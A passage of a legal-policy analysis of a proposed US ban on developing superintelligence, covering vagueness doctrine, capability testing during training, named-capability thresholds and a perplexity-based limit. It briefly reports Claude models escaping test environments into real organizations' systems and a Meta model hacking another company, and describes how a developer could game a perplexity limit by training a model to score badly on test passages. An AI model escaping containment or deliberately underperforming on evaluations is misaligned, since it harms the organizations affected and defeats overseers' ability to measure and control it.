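But Scalia also wrote that the Court did not doubt the constitutionality of laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to what somebody actually did. A jury applying the first test would have a real model and real experimental results to consider. The second test is closer to the clause in *Johnson*, so it may be more vulnerable to a vagueness challenge. A jury would have to imagine an attempt to disempower humanity, estimate the system's chance of success and decide whether that chance made its capabilities "sufficient".

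### How the bill's defenders could reply

One reply is that a law is less vague if prosecutors have to prove knowledge. The Supreme Court said this in *McFadden v. United States* (2015), eight days before *Johnson*. The law in that case banned drugs "substantially similar" to controlled ones, a comparison about as open-ended as the bill's. Stephen McFadden had sold stimulants known as bath salts. The Court held that prosecutors had to prove he knew what he was dealing with, which they could do by showing that he knew the features that made the drug illegal, even if he didn't know its legal status.

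This reply only partly helps the bill. Recklessness is easier to prove than knowledge, so requiring it narrows a law less. As in *Staples*, the requirement also mostly concerns facts about the product, so it would still be unclear which humans a developer should compare a model with.

Another reply is that the department could supply the missing detail by rule. Similarly, under federal drug law, the attorney general can make it a crime to sell a new drug by adding it to an official list. The Supreme Court upheld a temporary form of this power in *Touby v. United States* (1991). In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Court also reasoned that businesses can be expected to study the rules that affect them and to ask officials about unclear ones. That expectation is fair for OpenAI or Google, which employ many lawyers.

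This is the best reply, provided that Congress authorizes the department to define superintelligence and the department does so before anyone goes to trial. The pause would start immediately. If the ban did too, it could be in force for a year or more before the department published its first rule.

Defenders can also point out that other criminal laws use broad standards. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids restraints of trade and now carries up to 10 years in prison. The Supreme Court rejected a vagueness challenge to it in *Nash v. United States* (1913), where Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that people's fates often depend on correctly estimating a matter of degree. But courts had already limited the Sherman Act to unreasonable restraints, and prosecutors mostly bring criminal cases over obvious violations such as price-fixing. Nobody has comparable experience with superintelligence,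 and that experience should be developed before the first trial.

A court that found the definition too vague could narrow it instead of striking it down. In *Skilling v. United States* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a vague fraud law by limiting it to bribes and kickbacks. A judge could similarly limit the first test to systems that outperform the best humans in nearly every domain. That seems more likely than striking down the whole ban, but the narrowed definition would be close to Bostrom's, which covers far fewer systems than Sanders and Casar's.

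### The problem of knowing before training

Even a clear definition would leave a timing problem, because the bill bans development and developers may learn what a model can do only after training it. Ganglani similarly calls enforcement "a forecasting problem" because he thinks no existing system meets the definition.

A company could therefore begin training in good faith and have a superintelligence a few months later. If its staff really didn't expect that result, they would probably avoid prison because they hadn't acted deliberately or recklessly. But the system would still exist, which is what the ban is meant to prevent.

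Developers can make some predictions from smaller models. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company accurately predicted GPT-4's final error at predicting text from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth as much compute. Particular abilities were harder to predict. A developer might know in advance how well a model will predict the next word without knowing whether it will do accounting better than most accountants.

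Testing during training is more promising. Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) required tests for dangerous abilities whenever effective compute (compute adjusted for better training methods) had grown fourfold. The company wanted warning signs to appear while a model would still need a sixfold increase in effective compute to become dangerous.

Suppose a model will become dangerous at 24 units of compute and the warning signs appear at 4. In the worst case, the company tests the model at 3.9 units, just too early to see them. Its next test comes at 15.6 units, still well short of 24. The method works as long as the safety margin is larger than the gap between tests and the warning signs appear that early.

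Congress could build this into the ban by requiring tests at fixed intervals, making companies stop when a model showed the warning signs, and protecting those that stopped from prosecution. If a company continued after a warning, that would then be strong evidence of recklessness.

The tests would have to be good, though, because testers could easily underestimate a half-trained model that has not yet had the fine-tuning and tools that would show its full ability. Testing can also be dangerous. MeriTalk reports that Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models got out of outside companies' test environments and into the real systems of three organizations. One of Meta's models hacked another company after a mistake in setting up a test gave it internet access.

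Faster progress would make all of this harder. *Technical primer*, published on 30 November 2026 by the British government's AI Security Institute, explains that AI systems doing AI research could speed up progress beyond people's ability to measure capabilities and assess risks. A testing schedule that was safe one year might then leave too little margin the next.

S. 2938, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, would instead put testing before the permanent rules. Under the text on Congress.wiki, the secretary of energy would have 360 days after enactment to send Congress a detailed plan for federal oversight, based on data from the testing program. Congress could then write a definition that evaluators already knew how to apply. But a company might build a superintelligence while Congress waited for the plan.

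### Critics who want a different scope

Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI thought a more measured approach was necessary "to get this right", but in the statement Roll Call quoted, he did not say which part of the bill he would narrow. He could accept the ban on superintelligence and still object to the precursor ban or the pause.

Steinhauser had called earlier in September for President Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, to reach an "enforceable, verifiable" deal on AI. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, wanted an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". Inspectors from one country can count chips in another's data center, but two rival governments would find it much harder to agree that a model "exceeds" human cognition. An international ban would therefore need a more measurable definition than a domestic one.

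The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank whose funders include technology companies, disagrees more fundamentally with laws of this kind. In *Ten Principles for Regulation That Does Not Harm AI Innovation* (2023), ITIF's Daniel Castro advises lawmakers to define AI clearly so that they don't regulate other software by accident. He would regulate what AI systems do instead of making special rules for the technology, and allow them to do whatever is legal for people.

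The report predates the bill, but the first test directly conflicts with these principles because it would ban a system for doing lawful work better than people do. Castro's approach suits harms that a court can assess afterwards, such as bias in a hiring program. It is much less suitable for a system that could disempower humanity, because there might be no court left to assess the harm.

### Tests for named dangerous capabilities

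Lawmakers could ban particular dangerous abilities and specify a test for each, instead of comparing AI with humans in general. The bill's precursor characteristics partly follow this approach, but the bill uses phrases such as "greatly accelerate" without specifying a test for them.

Anthropic has a more exact threshold for the same danger, which Cotra (2026) describes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The company must observe or expect overall progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and the cause must plausibly be AI that automates research rather than, for example, more chips.

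Even this left room for disagreement. In early November 2026, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 6 November, Cotra concluded from METR's report on the company that it already had. Four days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, but it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A company can responsibly take precautions based on an expectation, but a jury would have much more trouble reaching a verdict on that basis, and would also have to decide which of the company's models caused the acceleration.

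Still, more evidence could settle a dispute over whether progress has doubled, which is narrower than a dispute over what "greatly" means. The main drawback of naming capabilities in a law is that lawmakers can list only the dangers they have thought of.

### A limit based on perplexity

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick.

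Before each word of a text, the model assigns a probability to every word that might come next. (In practice it predicts word fragments.) If the words that actually follow had probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

Suppose a model has seen the first word of the sentence "The court dismissed the case" and gives "court" a probability of 1/8, "dismissed" 1/4, "the" 1/2 and "case" 1/4. The product is 1/256, and the fourth root of 256 is 4, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. A model that gave each of the four words a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would set a minimum.

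Perplexity has advantages over the bill's first test. A developer can measure it throughout training with little compute, and it is closely related to the prediction error that OpenAI forecast before it trained GPT-4. A company could therefore often tell in advance whether a planned model would cross a perplexity threshold.

Next-token prediction is a poor measure of human level, however. In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people were consistently worse at it than even a small version of GPT-3. By this measure, AI overtook people before ChatGPT existed. The limits would have to be based on something else, such as how dangerous earlier models with similar scores had turned out to be.

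Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies toward more reinforcement learning.

His objections are strong. A model can become much better at hacking or mathematics by practicing on problems, without becoming any better at predicting ordinary text. A company whose model had reached the perplexity limit could hold its perplexity there and focus entirely on that kind of training. It could also make the model look weaker by training it to predict the test passages badly, which would barely reduce its other abilities. Regulators could make this harder by keeping the passages secret.

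Altman and Brockman proposed an agreement that companies could revise over time, so an imperfect measure would be workable. A permanent criminal ban leaves less room for error. In such a law, perplexity would be more useful for deciding when a company must stop and test a model than for deciding whether anyone goes to prison.
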